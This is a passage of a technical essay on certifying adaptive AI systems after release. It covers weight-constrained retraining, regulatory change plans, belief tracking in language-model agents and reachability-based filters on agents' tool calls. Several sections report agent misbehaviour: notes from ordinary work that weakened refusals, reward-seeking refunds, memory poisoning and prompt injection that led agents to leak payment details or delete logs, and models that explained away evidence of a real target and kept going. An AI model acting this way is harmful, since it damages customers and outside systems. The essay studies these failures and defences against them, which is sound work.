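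The certificate also does not cover the new task, which is a serious gap for a delivery robot that moves to another street. In Frozen Lake, the proof covers only the old holes. The agents avoided the new ones in most runs, but the certificate does not guarantee that they will. The network also receives an indicator of which task it is in, and the proof covers only states in which that indicator shows the first task, so it would not cover a robot with the wrong map loaded.

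The method also needs a finite list of states. An 8×8 grid has 64 squares, but the delivery robot's joint state is continuous, so the developer would have to divide it into cells and prove that the label is correct throughout each one. The label covers only the next step, and the proof assumes that every listed state has at least one safe action, but a robot moving at full speed just in front of a wall has none. Reachability analysis could solve this problem if the developer labelled as unsafe any action that leads out of the safe set. Anisimov and colleagues similarly suggest taking the labels from a shield.

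The other obstacle is scale, since SafeAdapt was tested on networks with only two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units each. Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so a deeper network would have to stay closer to its original weights, perhaps too close to learn anything. The demonstration is convincing on problems small enough to enumerate, but I don't expect a certifier to see SafeAdapt in a product soon.

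### Testing each candidate before release

*High-confidence policy improvement*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the developer retrain by any method and then tests the result. The developer splits the recorded data in two, uses one part to find a new policy and keeps the other for the test. The test computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance that holds with, say, 95 percent confidence. If the bound is below the required level, the old policy stays in use.

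The recordings come from the old policy, so the test has to reweight them. If the new policy takes some action twice as often as the old one did, a run that contains this action counts double. These factors multiply along a run, and 20 such actions give a weight of about a million. A few runs can then dominate the estimate and leave the bound too loose for any new policy to pass. The method therefore suits short tasks and modest changes. A related method limits how much more often the new policy may take any action. Anisimov and colleagues criticise it on the same grounds, because its bound on violations grows with the length of the episode until it is useless.

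A developer with a trustworthy simulator can avoid reweighting by running the new policy itself. The developer needs 459 runs without a failure to show that the robot fails in at most 1 percent of crossings, with at most a 1 percent chance of approving a worse version. If that 1 percent chance of a wrong approval has to cover 20 candidates, each test is allowed only a 0.05 percent chance, which takes 757 runs without a failure. This small increase is enough only if the developer fixes the number of attempts beforehand.

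Such a test works for a network of any size and can cover the new street as well as the old one. But it gives only a failure rate over the tested crossings, and it could easily miss the kind of bad choice that the Poisoned Apple agents made in places they rarely visited. A developer could combine the two methods by keeping the weights inside a certified set to protect the old task and testing each candidate on the new task.

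The US Navy prototype mentioned earlier has such a gate. Goodman and colleagues keep two sets of weights, an active set that keeps learning and a reserved set. The active weights replace the reserved ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the reserved ones either fail those standards or perform worse. A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless someone has switched that requirement off.

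### Recovering the released file

Test reports and approvals usually refer to an exact file, so they no longer seem to apply after any change to the weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider this loss of certification a bigger drawback of learning after release than the computing time. Their paper, *In-Cell Learning*, shows how a language model can learn new facts while the released file stays recoverable bit for bit.

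In-cell learning relies on rounding. Developers often *quantize* a model, storing each weight as one of a few permitted values, 16 of them in a 4-bit file. If the permitted values near a weight are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, everything between 0.12 and 0.16 rounds to 0.14. In-cell learning adds a correction to each stored weight but keeps the sum within that interval. The sum might move from 0.14 to 0.155, which still rounds to 0.14. The corrections are in a separate file, and removing them restores the released model exactly.

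Liu and colleagues checked this on up to 24 billion weights at once. They report exceptions in only two long sequences of updates. In each, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its interval at the sixth update. The method also added 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts to published versions of two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma.

None of this shows that the updated model is as safe as the released one, and Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim the release's validation carries over. In their tests, one sequence of six updates lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, by 8.2 points after the first update, although the weights still rounded to the same file. In another case, training had gone badly wrong before the software forced the weights back into their intervals. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was then about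 2.1 million, compared with roughly 11 to 29 for a released model. This model could no longer produce sensible text, but it would have passed the check because every weight was inside its interval.

SafeAdapt also confines each weight to an interval, but it derives the interval from a safety condition, whereas the rounding grid has no connection with safety. A certificate for a model that uses in-cell learning should therefore identify both the released file and the file of corrections, and treat new corrections as new weights.

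The method is still useful for undoing updates. If an update causes trouble, the operator can return to the released model, exactly the version that the evidence describes, with no trace of the update left. The released model is a good fallback as long as it is still safe in present conditions.

### What regulators accept in advance

Regulators have mostly chosen to approve a plan for changes rather than a set of weights. The clearest example comes from medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out how manufacturers should describe future changes to devices that use AI. The plan has to list the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer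 can then make the listed changes without a new submission.

According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan has to state whether updates happen automatically or by hand, whether every device gets the same update or each site gets its own, and how often updates occur. The device must keep its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new submission, and most changes to the plan itself do need one.

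If similar rules applied to the delivery robot, its plan might cover refitting the likelihood ratios within their certified range and retraining the camera network on new recordings. Each version would have to pass the simulated crossings test. The plan would not cover adding a hypothesis for cyclists. How well this arrangement works depends almost entirely on the test, because the regulator approves the plan once and may not see the individual versions before they go into use.

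The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for the systems it classes as high-risk. Their duties are due to apply from late 2027 or 2028. Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must have covered the change. It also says that a change of operating system or software architecture may call for a new assessment, and that a change of intended purpose always does.

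The recital describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits the robot's belief updates, or a network that trains itself on the road, better than a network that engineers retrain and send out. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), retraining by engineers may still not require a new assessment if the first one accounted for it. The paper discusses several unclear cases involving software that ranks job applicants. An employer might retrain it every year on the latest applications, which can change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. Someone might lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes the risk without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes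 require a new assessment.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider who lists many possible changes has more work at the start and less later, but the list may be so vague that it covers almost anything. A certifier can guard against this by asking, for each entry, which test result would show that a change went beyond it.

An approved change to one component can also cause problems in others that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and others use that rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, within its approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the other systems may receive inputs outside the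 range in which their makers validated them. The ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. For the delivery robot, an improved camera network could similarly make an old observation model less reliable. A change plan should therefore list everything that uses the component's output and require tests of those parts too.

Aviation is more restrictive. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats the assurance of systems that learn in operation as a research topic, so for now applicants must specify a version that stays fixed in flight. Under existing US and European rules, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or any other aspect of airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs fuller scrutiny. Updating the weights of a neural network that the crew or the autopilot relies on would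 probably be a major change.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending its guidance to more kinds of machine learning. Its first regulatory proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a policy, and a developer can freeze the trained policy before the aircraft takes off, so including it in the guidance does not amount to permission to learn in flight.

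### Revising part of the safety case

None of these rules covers how to repair the safety argument for a changed component. In AMLAS, a method by Paterson and colleagues, the developer builds the safety case in six stages: the component's role in the system's hazards, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The developer must repeat the last stage after every update to the component, even one that looks trivial. In one of their examples, a car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores a road-sign detector's weights at lower precision, so the developer has to repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

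*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid repeating all six stages. When first writing the safety case, the developer identifies each assumption in it as something to monitor. For example, if the case for a speech recogniser assumes adult voices, the system needs a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor is triggered, or a developer wants to improve the system, people who understand the safety case assess which parts of it the change affects. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this automatically.

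An operator may be able to respond to changed conditions without a new model. If the delivery robot starts to meet many more cyclists than its certificate assumes, the operator can keep it off that path at rush hour and narrow the certificate to match. If retraining is the better choice, Picardi and colleagues suggest planning it to disturb as little of the evidence as possible, for example by freezing most of the network's layers and retraining the rest. The developer then has to justify the new data and labels but can keep the arguments about the old data. Picardi and colleagues hope the developer can also keep the arguments about the frozen layers.

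Evidence about the old data largely remains valid after an update, because changing the network does not make a correct label wrong. The case for reusing evidence about frozen layers is weaker, because retraining only the last layer can change the output for any image, including images the old network handled correctly. The developer therefore still has to test the complete network. Picardi and colleagues themselves warn that even small changes to the data can have unpredictable effects, and acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring models that learn incrementally.

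A safety case may also need revision when the component hasn't changed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, users found that the system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not foreseen. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, in the first of the six stages, although the network hadn't changed since they tested it.

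## What counts as a belief in a language-model agent

The delivery robot stores its belief as two probabilities, which an engineer can read at any moment and which change by a known formula. In a *language-model agent*, no number stands for a belief. Such an agent is a program in which a language model reads text, decides what to do next and acts through software tools, for example by searching a database, sending an email or paying out money. Suppose a shop uses one to handle refund requests. The agent can't observe whether a customer's parcel failed to arrive, but it treats the customer differently depending on what the evidence suggests, so it has something that works like a belief.

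Researchers measure substitutes for belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) uses the model's stated belief, which is its answer to a direct question, and its behaviour, which is the action it picks when each available action implies a view. Other researchers train a small program, called a probe, to estimate the belief from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These measures often disagree, so a certificate has to specify which one it refers to.

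### Context, memory and weights

The *context* is the text that the model reads before each step: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Every new line can change the next action. Anyone can read the context, but reading it doesn't reveal how much each line affects what the model does. When the text gets too long, software usually replaces the older parts with a summary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this summarization as irreversible and often lossy.

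A *persistent memory* is a store of notes that an agent keeps after a job ends. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested one on simulated conversations with bank customers, without changing the model's weights. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It could search these rules during later conversations but could add to them only after a conversation ended, which kept mistakes it was confident about out of the store.

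The agent attempted 97 tasks four times each, starting with an empty memory. With Mistral Large, an agent told only whether it had succeeded had 1.6 times the success rate of an agent without memory, and one also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure had 2.6 times that baseline rate. With Claude Sonnet 5, such corrections raised success from 25 to 40 percent. Some of this gain must come from remembering the answers to repeated tasks. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, though a program did nearly all the scoring by checking the final state of the bank's database.

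This memory is harder to certify than a plain list of notes. Software merges and deletes notes in the background and derives new ones that no agent wrote, so the agent's belief can change without any new observation. Replacing the model doesn't in itself reset the belief either, because one model can use notes that another built up. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read Claude Sonnet 5's notes.

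An agent's weights can also change after deployment. In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues describe a system that stores an agent's recent conversations, trains on them in the background and loads the result into the running model. The training changes only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones. They tested the system on Qwen3-8B, a small model, in 100 scenarios where another model tried to persuade it to break its instructions. With the best training method, the share of attempts it resisted rose from 27 to 75 percent. When they instead put examples from earlier scenarios in the context, the share was 24 percent.

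| Where the agent keeps it | What changes it | When it takes effect | Inspection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Messages, tool results, summaries | At the next step | Anyone can read the text | Delete the text, unless a summary has replaced it |
| Persistent memory | Notes after each job, and software that edits them | When the agent next retrieves the note | Note by note | Delete the note and any notes derived from it |
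| Weights | Training on recent jobs | When the software loads the new weights | Mostly by testing | Restore an earlier file, which also removes every later lesson |

An agent may need to remember a customer's preference tomorrow and a new refund policy next week. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that changes on such different timescales shouldn't all go into the weights. This is also good advice for certification, because an operator can't remove a single bad lesson from the weights the way they can delete a bad note.

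Some models have a part that combines features of both. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) studied a model that uses short sequences of words to look up rows in a large built-in table. Wu trained the model on seven tasks in a row, changing either only this table or an adapter, and measured how far the model's internal representation of general maths and code questions moved from the original.

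| What the training changed | Change on maths | Change on code |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the table | 26% | 15% |
| A new adapter for each task, merged into the model | 64% | 35% |
| One adapter throughout | 97% | 39% |

The change levelled off after the first task with the table but kept growing with either kind of adapter. The operator can inspect the changed rows and restore them. An input that uses none of the changed rows gets exactly the same output as before, so a developer could in principle repeat only the tests whose inputs use changed rows. That may still be most of the tests, since general maths questions moved by 26 percent. The table also learned new tasks less well, and later tasks interfered with earlier ones.

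### Whether learning from context follows Bayes' rule

If the weights stay fixed, all learning within a job happens through the context. A theoretical argument suggests that this learning might follow Bayes' rule. Suppose every training document has a hidden topic $\theta$ that determines which words are likely. The best possible prediction of the next word $y_{n+1}$ is then

$$p(y_{n+1} \mid y_{1:n}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y_{n+1} \mid y_{1:n}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid y_{1:n}),$$

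where the last factor is the Bayesian belief about the topic after $n$ words. Training rewards good predictions, so a model that predicted perfectly would behave as if it applied Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed it to.

Xie and colleagues showed in 2021 that a language model's learning from its prompt can amount to Bayesian inference when the training text is generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes whose states can't be observed directly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result assumes, among other things, that the topics are distinguishable, and that it doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. It also discusses later experiments in which small models came close to exact Bayesian predictions on controlled tasks. This shows that this kind of network can learn to approximate Bayes' rule, but it doesn't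 show that a deployed agent uses it.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with the *martingale property*: under the system's own predictions, a Bayesian belief never changes on average. If the system expected its belief to rise or fall on average, it should already have changed it. In the crossing example, suppose the car gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5. It expects a slow step with probability 0.25, which would raise its belief to 0.8. Any other movement would lower it to 0.4. The average is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, which equals the current belief.

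To apply the test to a language model, researchers have it continue a series of observations. They might show it 50 coin tosses and have it generate more. The generated tosses contain no new information, so the model's predicted chance of heads should stay the same on average. Most of the older models that Falck and colleagues tested passed over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses. When the observations were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

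Falck and colleagues give one reason long runs are worse. If the model has a 1 percent chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. An agent that works for hours takes far more than 100 steps.

If a belief fails the martingale test, no prior and fixed observation model could have produced it by Bayes' rule. A certifier then can't rely on the bound on how often the system sets the true hypothesis aside, because that bound requires each update to multiply the odds by exactly the ratio of the two likelihoods.

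The car that counts every observation twice is an example. A slow step takes its belief from 0.5 to 0.94 and any other movement takes it to 0.31, so the average under its own predictions is about 0.47, and it fails the test. If the person really is a pedestrian, the average odds against the truth after one step are

$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} + 0.6 \times 1.5^2 = 1.375$$

instead of 1. Ville's inequality requires odds that don't rise on average, so it no longer applies, which is why this car can set the truth aside more often than the bound allows.

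Passing the test isn't enough to restore the bound. Suppose a developer accidentally swaps the likelihoods for pedestrians and Segway riders. The car's beliefs are then consistent with its own predictions, so they pass, but each step a real pedestrian takes doubles the average odds against the truth.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its answer probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although it had received no new evidence. Showing the model five of its own independently generated answers beforehand reduced the shift. But on one set of questions, this also made the steadier beliefs less reliable, raising the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20.

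Good decisions don't prove that an agent has Bayesian beliefs. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to choose between slot machines after reading a list of earlier plays and payouts. In theory, an ideally trained network would choose each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. Some networks performed almost as well as a program that does this. Yet their choices changed when the researchers altered the list in ways that should make no difference, such as reordering the plays, and the networks that could take the martingale test failed it. Redesigning the networks to ignore the order didn't solve the problem. These tests detect deviations, but a certifier would also need to know how large they are.

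The most encouraging result comes from training a model to imitate Bayes' rule directly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user cares about four features, such as price and number of stops, and each has one of five possible weights, so there are at most 625 hypotheses, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. A copy of the model Gemma 2 trained on that program's recommendations agreed with the program in 84 percent of cases, and a copy trained on the users' true preferences agreed in 69 percent. The original model did little better than chance.

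Probes could recover an approximate belief from the middle layers of both trained copies. When the researchers inserted a different belief into the first copy, its recommendations partly shifted to match. But a probe's accuracy in recovering the correct belief didn't predict how closely the model's choices matched the Bayesian ones. A safety filter that used such a probe to read the agent's belief might therefore rely on something that has little to do with the agent's next action. Even on a task where every hypothesis was listed, the better copy departed from Bayes' rule one time in six.

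### How far beliefs move in use

Geng and colleagues asked models for their views before and after a task. Some models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. Others read long political texts or researched political topics on their own. The table shows how often the models' stated views and their choices of action changed.

| Model | Activity | Stated view changed | Action changed |
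|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 | Another model persuades it with information | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | Reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | Own research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

A good argument should have some effect, so a change of view isn't necessarily an error. The gap between the last two columns is more worrying for a certifier, because an operator who checked Claude 4 Sonnet only by asking for its views would have missed many of the changes in its actions. In the longer persuasion tests, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later rounds.

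Notes can have a larger effect than conversation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of software repairs and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the notes but 54.4 percent with them, and with the notes it successfully carried out 20.6 percent. Its weights had not changed. The notes came from ordinary repair work, so a reviewer checking them for harmful content might well have approved every one.

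A true note can also mislead an agent. If a refund agent records that customers who got refunds left good ratings, it may start offering refunds that nobody asked for. Shao and colleagues wrote histories of this kind for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the customer or the business. The researchers designed the histories to elicit this behavior, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

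The same study found that models became less safe when they trained on tasks they had set themselves, and the decline was gradual in two models tested every ten steps. Fallah and colleagues saw the opposite, probably because their training rewarded the model for following its instructions. The behavior that training rewards may matter more than whether the weights change.

To find the note responsible for a bad action, an operator needs to know what the agent would have done without it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *memory drift* for cases where a false or malicious note diverts an agent from its task. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five notes. One looks routine but leads the agent to send the payment details to an attacker. Checks on the wording instead flag another note that looks suspicious but is harmless.

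Their method goes back to the moment before an action, rewrites one note to remove any suspect instruction, and runs the rest of the job again. If the harm disappears, that note caused it. Five notes require five reruns for every action, which is too slow during a real booking. The researchers therefore do the reruns beforehand and use the results to train a model that estimates each note's risk in a single pass. They report that it identifies harmful notes accurately. However, the reruns can miss harmful notes that duplicate each other. If two notes contain the same false payment address, rewriting either one alone changes nothing, so both look harmless.

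### Explaining the evidence away

In 2026, several Claude models took harmful actions against real outside systems during security exercises. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic investigated how the models had interpreted the evidence, most thoroughly for Claude Mythos 5, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

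The investigators showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its steps. In 72 percent it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

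The instructions did give the model a reason to expect a simulation. Under Bayes' rule, that reason belongs in the prior and shouldn't change whether new evidence favors a simulation or the real internet. The exception is a simulation so elaborate that it would produce everything the real internet does. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the belief never changes. The model sometimes reasoned this way, for instance when it found many real websites and called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

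The agent's stated belief also changed without new evidence. When investigators paused a copy of the run and asked for the probability that its target was real, the agent answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. A safety filter with a 5 percent threshold would have guarded against a real target after the first answer but not after the second. Later in the run, software condensed the context a second time, and the share of answers that admitted a possible real-world effect jumped from near zero to about 40 percent. A summary adds no evidence, so this jump can't be a Bayesian update.

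A more accurate stated belief would not have been enough to stop the model. The investigators edited the record at the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, so that the evidence pointed more clearly to a real target. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of them, much the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

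Reminders also wore off quickly. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns when a message about the permitted scope was the last thing in the context, but in 40 percent when the message came three turns earlier. In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about how far that comparison applies to real systems.

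*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to look for this kind of bias before release. The developer records a model's belief before and after it reasons about each of many questions, then checks whether the starting belief predicts the change, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian. If high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is becoming more convinced of whatever it already thought. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers, so the check is practical for unsettled questions.

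### What a belief-conditioned guarantee would need

A belief-conditioned guarantee needs a list of hypotheses, a known learning rule and an observation model. The designer can write the list for a narrow question. For example, the refund agent might consider only "the parcel arrived" and "the parcel didn't arrive". The other questions that affect the agent's actions have no such list, and a threshold has no meaning for a hypothesis that nobody wrote down. For instance, few designers would have thought to list "this exercise is real" before the 2026 incident.

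In one sense, the learning rule is known exactly. With fixed weights and no persistent memory, the belief state is the context, and each update adds the latest text to it. The stacked equation for the joint state then applies without approximation, but the context has too many possible values. A context of 100,000 word pieces, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000, has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible values, while the driving example, already far too large for a grid, had $10^{200}$. Bayes' rule would help by reducing this text to a few probabilities, but the tests don't justify assuming that a deployed agent follows it.

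If an agent has persistent memory, its state also includes the stored notes, and its learning rule includes the software that edits them. If the agent is trained while in service, the training procedure and its data must be included too. A developer can still run the complete agent many times to bound its failure rate over a stated distribution of jobs, but has to repeat the runs when the notes or weights change.

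The observation model is the hardest to supply, because an agent's observations are mostly text. People who want a refund write some of that text, and a dishonest customer can copy an honest one's message word for word. In the incident, the same result also supported one conclusion when the language model read it alone and the opposite conclusion in context, and an observation model that shifts with the conversation can't support the bound.

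The designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the belief outside the language model. Suppose past cases show that the courier's location record places the parcel at the right address in 20 percent of honest claims and 80 percent of false ones. A short program can then apply Bayes' rule to that record, and the language model only has to look the record up, much as the camera network measures movements for the delivery robot. The certifier can check how often the model looks up the wrong record. The certificate covers only the belief about whether the claim is honest, not anything else the agent may conclude during the job, such as that the customer isn't real.

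## Which guarantees carry over to language-model agents

A certifier can establish what an agent's tools allow it to do, even without being able to establish what the agent believes. The refund agent may become convinced of almost anything during a conversation, but it can send money only through a payment tool, and software between the model and that tool can block the call. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proves a bound on the risk of harm when such a filter is in place. The bound holds for any language model that the developer connects.

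### Reducing an agent to a few facts

A language model's state is its whole context, which has too many possible values to analyse. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of *Boolean predicates*, statements that are either true or false. For the refund agent, they might be "the agent has read the courier's record", "a person has approved the refund" and "money has gone out without approval". Three such statements give at most eight states. The actions are types of tool call, such as reading the record, messaging the customer or paying. If the risk depends on the details of a call, the developer splits the type, for example into payments below and above 50 dollars.

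A state is unsafe if money has gone out without approval, and the analysis treats unsafe states as permanent. The agent can always halt, which hands the job to a person. The filter is a table of the actions permitted in each state. The aim is to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of calls.

For each combination of state and action, called a row, the developer lists every possible next state and counts how often each one occurred in past logs. The usual error formulas don't apply to these counts if the number of calls depends on their results, as it does when an agent gives up on a tool after its first failure. The developer therefore chooses a number $n$ for each row before looking at the logs, and uses exactly the first $n$ observations. If a row has fewer than $n$, the analysis allows any probabilities over its listed outcomes.

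With $m$ listed outcomes in each of $R$ rows, and a permitted chance $\delta$ that any row is wrong, the true probabilities lie within a distance

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^m-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

of the observed frequencies. The distance is the sum of the differences over all outcomes, ignoring their signs. For 4,000 observations, 3 outcomes, 96 rows and an error of 5 percent, the logarithm of $6 \times 96/0.05 = 11{,}520$ is 9.35, and $\beta$ is about 0.068. Probability that moves from one outcome to another counts twice in that sum, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so at most 0.034 can move.

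### The worst model in the worst environment

The calculation works backwards from the end of the job, as in reachability analysis. The risk $\bar V_0$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. With $k$ calls left, it is

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{D}(s)}\ \max_{q \in \mathcal{C}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(s)$ contains the permitted actions and $\mathcal{C}_{s,a}$ the probabilities that the logs can't rule out. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and a halted job keeps the value 0. The inner maximum moves up to $\beta/2$ of probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. The outer maximum picks the most dangerous permitted call.

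The bound doesn't depend on the model because of the outer maximum. However a language model chooses among the permitted actions, its risk can't exceed that of the worst one. Its beliefs, notes and weights affect only which action it picks. The same bound therefore applies to a freshly installed model, one whose memory has drifted, and one under an attacker's complete control. The developer can also replace the model without repeating the analysis. In the Isaacs equation, the car was the careful player and the pedestrian its opponent, but here the agent is the opponent.

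Suppose a permitted call has never led to an unauthorised payment in 4,000 observations, but such a payment is on the call's list of possible outcomes. Under the analysis, the developer has to assume a 3.4 percent chance of one each time the call is made. A model that makes the call ten times could cause an unauthorised payment with probability $1 - 0.966^{10}$, about 29 percent. To certify a risk of 5 percent over ten calls, the developer would need about 179,000 observations of that call. It takes much less work to build the tool so that the harmful outcome can't happen and can be left off the list.

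### How the filter did in tests

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a 7-by-7 grid for which they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to get around an unsafe block of nine cells, and it could slip on any move. Their software used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 0.10 to build a filter with a certified risk of 0.072 over 16 steps. The true worst-case risk was 0.009. They repeated the process with 100 fresh sets of logs, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the original filter forbade about half of the available combinations of cell and move. It would have forbidden only about a quarter if the method could have used all the logged observations.

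The second test was a simulated file system in which the agent had to change a production directory after getting confirmation. It could do harm by changing the directory's permissions before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did neither. An analysis that treated the logged frequencies as exact gave these unseen routes no chance of harm, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversary then did harm every time. The new filter allowed for an unseen step having up to a 100 percent chance of causing any outcome on its list. It forbade 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and call, and the adversary never succeeded.

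Baheri and Wei then put three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, behind the same filter without adjusting it. They ran each size at two randomness settings. In 39 of every 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The table shows results for the scripted agent and for the three models at the less random setting.

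| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Task done without filter | Task done with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter, across all seven controllers, had an unsafe outcome. Without the filter, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7 percent of episodes. The middle-sized model did the task better with the filter, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never finished the task at this setting, because blocking a call doesn't give a model the ability to do the task.

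Without the proof, 150 failure-free episodes would show only that each controller's failure rate is below about 2 percent. These small models are also weak adversaries by late-2026 standards. Only the proof extends the result to stronger models, so the certifier has to check the proof's assumptions carefully.

### What the developer has to get right

The predicates must capture all the relevant history, so that once the state and the action are known, nothing else in the transcript changes the odds of the next state. Baheri and Wei check this by testing whether the previous state still helps to predict the next one. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected a fault in four of the seven rows that had enough data. But passing the test doesn't prove that the predicates are complete.

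The test is also too imprecise to support the bound. If history can shift the probabilities in a row by a distance of up to $\eta$, the certified risk over $T$ calls rises by as much as $T\eta/2$. On the grid, where the assumption is true by construction, chance alone produced an apparent $\eta$ of 0.14. A real effect of that size could add 1.12 to the risk over 16 steps, which makes the bound useless. The grid's risk limit allowed an increase of only 0.028, which an $\eta$ of 0.0035 could produce.

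The environment must also respond in the same way to every agent. A file system does, but a customer replies differently to a persuasive message than to a blunt one, even though both are the same type of call. The proof still works if the developer ignores the logs for such calls and allows for any listed reply, with any probability. This makes little difference for refunds, since a reply can't move money by itself.

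Finally, each list of outcomes has to be complete. Suppose the payment tool sometimes times out and pays twice when the agent tries again. If the developer listed only "paid" and "declined", the guarantee fails. Adding outcomes to a list is always safe and has a modest effect on the distance $\beta$, which rises from 0.068 to 0.097 in the example above with 16 outcomes instead of 3. Listing harmful outcomes has a larger downside, because the analysis then assigns each of them some probability at every call.

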